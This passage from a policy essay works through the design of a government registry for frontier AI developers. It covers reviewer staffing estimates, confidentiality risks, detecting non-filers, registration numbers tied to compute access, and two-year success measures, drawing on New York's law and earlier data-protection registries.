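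Companies might also tone down their internal reports once they knew that officials would read them. An auditor could check for this by asking for drafts. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, covers part of an Anthropic risk report. Anthropic gave METR a draft of its own internal review of that report. If the filed versions became shorter and blander than the drafts, the registry would be damaging the documents it depended on.

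### Who has to read it

An official named in the entry would read each filing and reply within two weeks, saying they had no questions, sending a list of questions, or asking to test the model. New York developers must name three people to receive the state's inquiries, but the state doesn't have to make any. Its office must review developers' incident reports, but the same section doesn't require it to review their quarterly summaries of risk from internal use.

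In 2011, European authorities asked for the freedom to do nothing with the filings they received, and a duty to reply would take that freedom away. The best argument against the duty is that companies would treat "no questions" as approval and cite it in court after an accident. Officials who feared blame might ask pointless questions to protect themselves, or delay projects. The law could state that a reply is not approval, though judges and newspapers might still treat it as approval. Identical replies, or replies that always came on the last day, would probably mean that officials had stopped reading the filings.

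### How many readers it takes

Suppose that thirty developers each train one important model a year and send the registry four filings about it, or 120 filings in total. A reviewer might need 10 hours for the plan of the training run, 80 for the risk assessment before internal use, 60 for the documents before release and 10 for the yearly confirmation. That is 160 hours for each developer and 4,800 hours in total, enough work for three people at 1,600 hours a year.

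A database registry could not have spent 40 hours on each form. If 200,000 organisations each filed once a year, that would take 5,000 staff. At ten minutes a form, the work would take about 33,000 hours a year, or 21 staff.

The general formula is

readers = filings × hours per filing / 1,600.

| Invented case | Filings a year | Average time per filing | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 developers, one model each | 120 | 40 hours | 3 |
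| The same, with 320 hours for each risk assessment | 120 | 100 hours | 7.5 |
| 30 developers, six models each | 570 | 48 hours | 17 |
| 5,000 companies, including firms that fine-tune | 20,000 | 40 hours | 500 |
| 200,000 databases, checked quickly | 200,000 | 10 minutes | 21 |
| 200,000 databases, read carefully | 200,000 | 40 hours | 5,000 |

Eighty hours may be too few to review a risk assessment. When METR reviewed one section of Anthropic's report, it asked more than two dozen questions, and the report relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had not published. An official who spent two hours writing and following up each of 25 questions would need 50 hours for the questions alone. An assessment with several such sections could easily take 320 hours, and the office would then need seven to eight readers.

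The number of models filed matters even more. The office would need 17 readers if developers filed for all six of their yearly models, but about six readers if they filed only for those that were their best in some respect, say two of the six.

Filings would also bunch together, because companies often hurry to match a rival's release. Three readers can do about 92 hours of work in an average week. If six developers filed risk assessments in the same week, the readers would have 480 hours of work, which would take them more than five weeks. The office would need eight readers to answer within two weeks. It could keep a few specialists on call, or let readers send their most urgent questions first.

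None of this is expensive. If a reader costs $250,000 a year and the 30 developers split the cost equally, three readers would cost each developer $25,000 a year and 17 would cost each about $142,000. New York already charges developers for administering its law, and $142,000 is about 0.03 per cent of the revenue at which that law starts to apply to a company. Recruiting readers would be harder, because anyone able to judge a frontier model's risks can earn far more at the company that built it.

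New York's small office could quickly run out of staff time. Spangler reports that its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, was head of compliance at an AI security company. If ten developers each sent a summary every quarter, and each summary took 40 hours to read, reading them all would take 1,600 hours a year, about one person's full working year. The office would still have to review incident reports and prepare the annual report it owes the governor and legislature.

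A wider trigger would recreate the database problem. If a registry had no revenue test and added the original model's compute to a company's own, a business that spent a few thousand dollars fine-tuning a frontier model could count as its developer.

If 5,000 businesses then had to send four filings each, three readers could spend about 14 minutes on each filing, roughly what Swedish officials spent on a simplified licence application in the 1970s. With 7,200 businesses, the time would fall to ten minutes, the same as for the 200,000 databases. A registry could grow to this size, since China's algorithm register already has entries from nearly 4,000 organisations.

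The readers would be overloaded long before then. With sixty developers instead of thirty, they would have 20 hours for each filing and would probably skip the questions that require the most thought. Hiring 500 readers would not solve the problem, because the cost would still be $25,000 a company, and a small business would refuse to pay that or try to avoid it.

### What the public can see

The public would see names, filing dates, yes-or-no answers about tests, and a link to the developer's published report, and the rest would be confidential. Few people read Europe's long public descriptions, while researchers used California's short list of data brokers to test hundreds of companies.

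This arrangement creates a new danger, since one office would hold the training sites, schedules and full risk reports of every leading developer, and foreign spies would want to break into it. New York may also pass reports on to other government bodies, and each copy could be stolen. The registry could leave the most sensitive documents at the developer's premises, where its readers would go to see them, and store only a hash of each to reveal any later change. Visits take time, but a break-in at the registry would expose less.

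The public entry would be failing if developers withheld more of its fields each year, or if two years passed without a complaint, tip or article that relied on it.

### How to find developers that don't file

Twice a year, staff would compare the register with lists that don't depend on developers' filings, such as Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and cloud companies' records of their largest customers. Similar comparisons for the data broker registers produced many leads, but many of them came to nothing.

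The same would happen with AI, because public estimates of compute have often been too high. But with thirty developers, false leads would take little time. If the lists turned up 15 unregistered companies and each took 10 hours to check, the work would take 150 hours, less than a tenth of one reader's working year.

No outside list would include a company that secretly trained a model on its own chips, but some of its employees would know about the model. Spangler writes that New York's attorney general has publicised a portal where technology workers can report dangerous and possibly illegal AI development. A registry should also check its entries against these reports.

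The office would know the registry had failed if it learned of an unregistered developer from a newspaper, as the commissioner in Hesse learned about the clinic's computer.

### What should depend on registration

Each registered developer would receive a number. Cloud companies could not start a job above the compute threshold for a customer without a number, and businesses would check the number before buying access to a model. McKernon and colleagues propose a similar duty for users. App stores in China and the agency that shares health data in Britain already make checks like these.

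A registration number should give companies something they want. AI developers would have a reason to register if they needed a number to rent chips or win customers. California's deletion platform, by contrast, discourages data brokers from registering.

Officials could then stop a project by delaying its number, which would turn the registry into a licensing office. China's filing system works this way. To prevent this, the website would issue the number as soon as a developer completed the form, and officials would need a court order to withdraw it. Safety duties would apply to every developer above the thresholds, with or without a number, to avoid repeating the mistake in Britain's 1984 act.

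The registration number would not constrain a developer that owned its chips and sold nothing, so the office would still need outside lists and whistleblowers to find such companies. The office should also count how often cloud companies and customers look up a number. If they hardly ever did, the number would not be giving developers a reason to register.

### When to delete a field

A field would lapse automatically if no official had relied on it for a question, test or inspection in two years. European authorities knew in 2011 that some of their fields were useless, but they kept collecting them because the Directive required it. They also had little idea who used their registers. Many kept no statistics, and the Working Party found that those that did couldn't tell use by the public from use by their own staff. Separate logins would distinguish the two cheaply.

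Some information is worth keeping even if it is rarely used. Officials might not need a company's emergency contact for ten years and then need it within minutes. The office could have staff phone the contacts in a yearly drill, which would count as use. To keep any other unused field, officials would have to publish a reason.

Staff might keep a field they like on the form by citing it in pointless questions, so the office would publish how often they used each field and what resulted. If the form grew from eight fields to twenty in a few years and readers still relied on the same five, the clause would not be working.

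### Judging the registry after two years

With thirty developers, the office would have received 240 filings after two years. It would then publish four measures, based on records its staff had kept since the first day.

| Measure | Worrying result | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Filings that led to a question, test or inspection | Fewer than 12 of 240 | A badly designed form also leads to questions |
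| Non-filers found | Journalists find one first | Zero means little if nobody looked |
| Median age of entries | More than six months | Developers can confirm details without checking them |
| Fields used | Fewer than half | Officials can cite a field for no good reason |

Suppose that 80 filings led to a question, 15 to a test and five to an inspection. Some of the questions might only make up for gaps in the form, so the office should also report how often a developer changed something as a result, and how often officials already knew about the problem from another source. Ten changes that officials would not otherwise have obtained would be better evidence that the registry is useful than 80 questions.

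Inspecting a few developers at random would provide a comparison. If inspections prompted by filings found more problems than random ones, the filings would be helping officials choose where to look. Two years would produce too few inspections to settle this. If five inspections prompted by filings found three problems and five random ones found one, the difference could easily be luck, so the office would have to combine results over many years.

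The office should publish both the number of leads it checked and the number of non-filers it found. If it checked 15 leads and found no non-filers, the register would probably be nearly complete.

The age of an entry is the time since the developer last confirmed or changed it. If developers send their four filings a year at even intervals, no entry is ever more than three months old, and the median age across the register should be about six weeks. A median above six months would mean that many developers had stopped filing or had trained no important models.

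A recently confirmed entry can still be wrong, as GAO found at the Forest Service in 1987. With only thirty entries, staff could check the facts in every one. They could also report how many of the developers' emergency contacts answered the phone during the drill.

Lawmakers should decide in advance which results would end the registry. The EU collected no figures like these before it abandoned its general duty to notify, so its lawmakers relied largely on opinions. A law could end the duty to file after two years if fewer than 12 filings have led to a question, test or inspection and the office has found no non-filers. Officials could reach 12 by asking trivial questions, so an outside auditor would have to decide which questions count.
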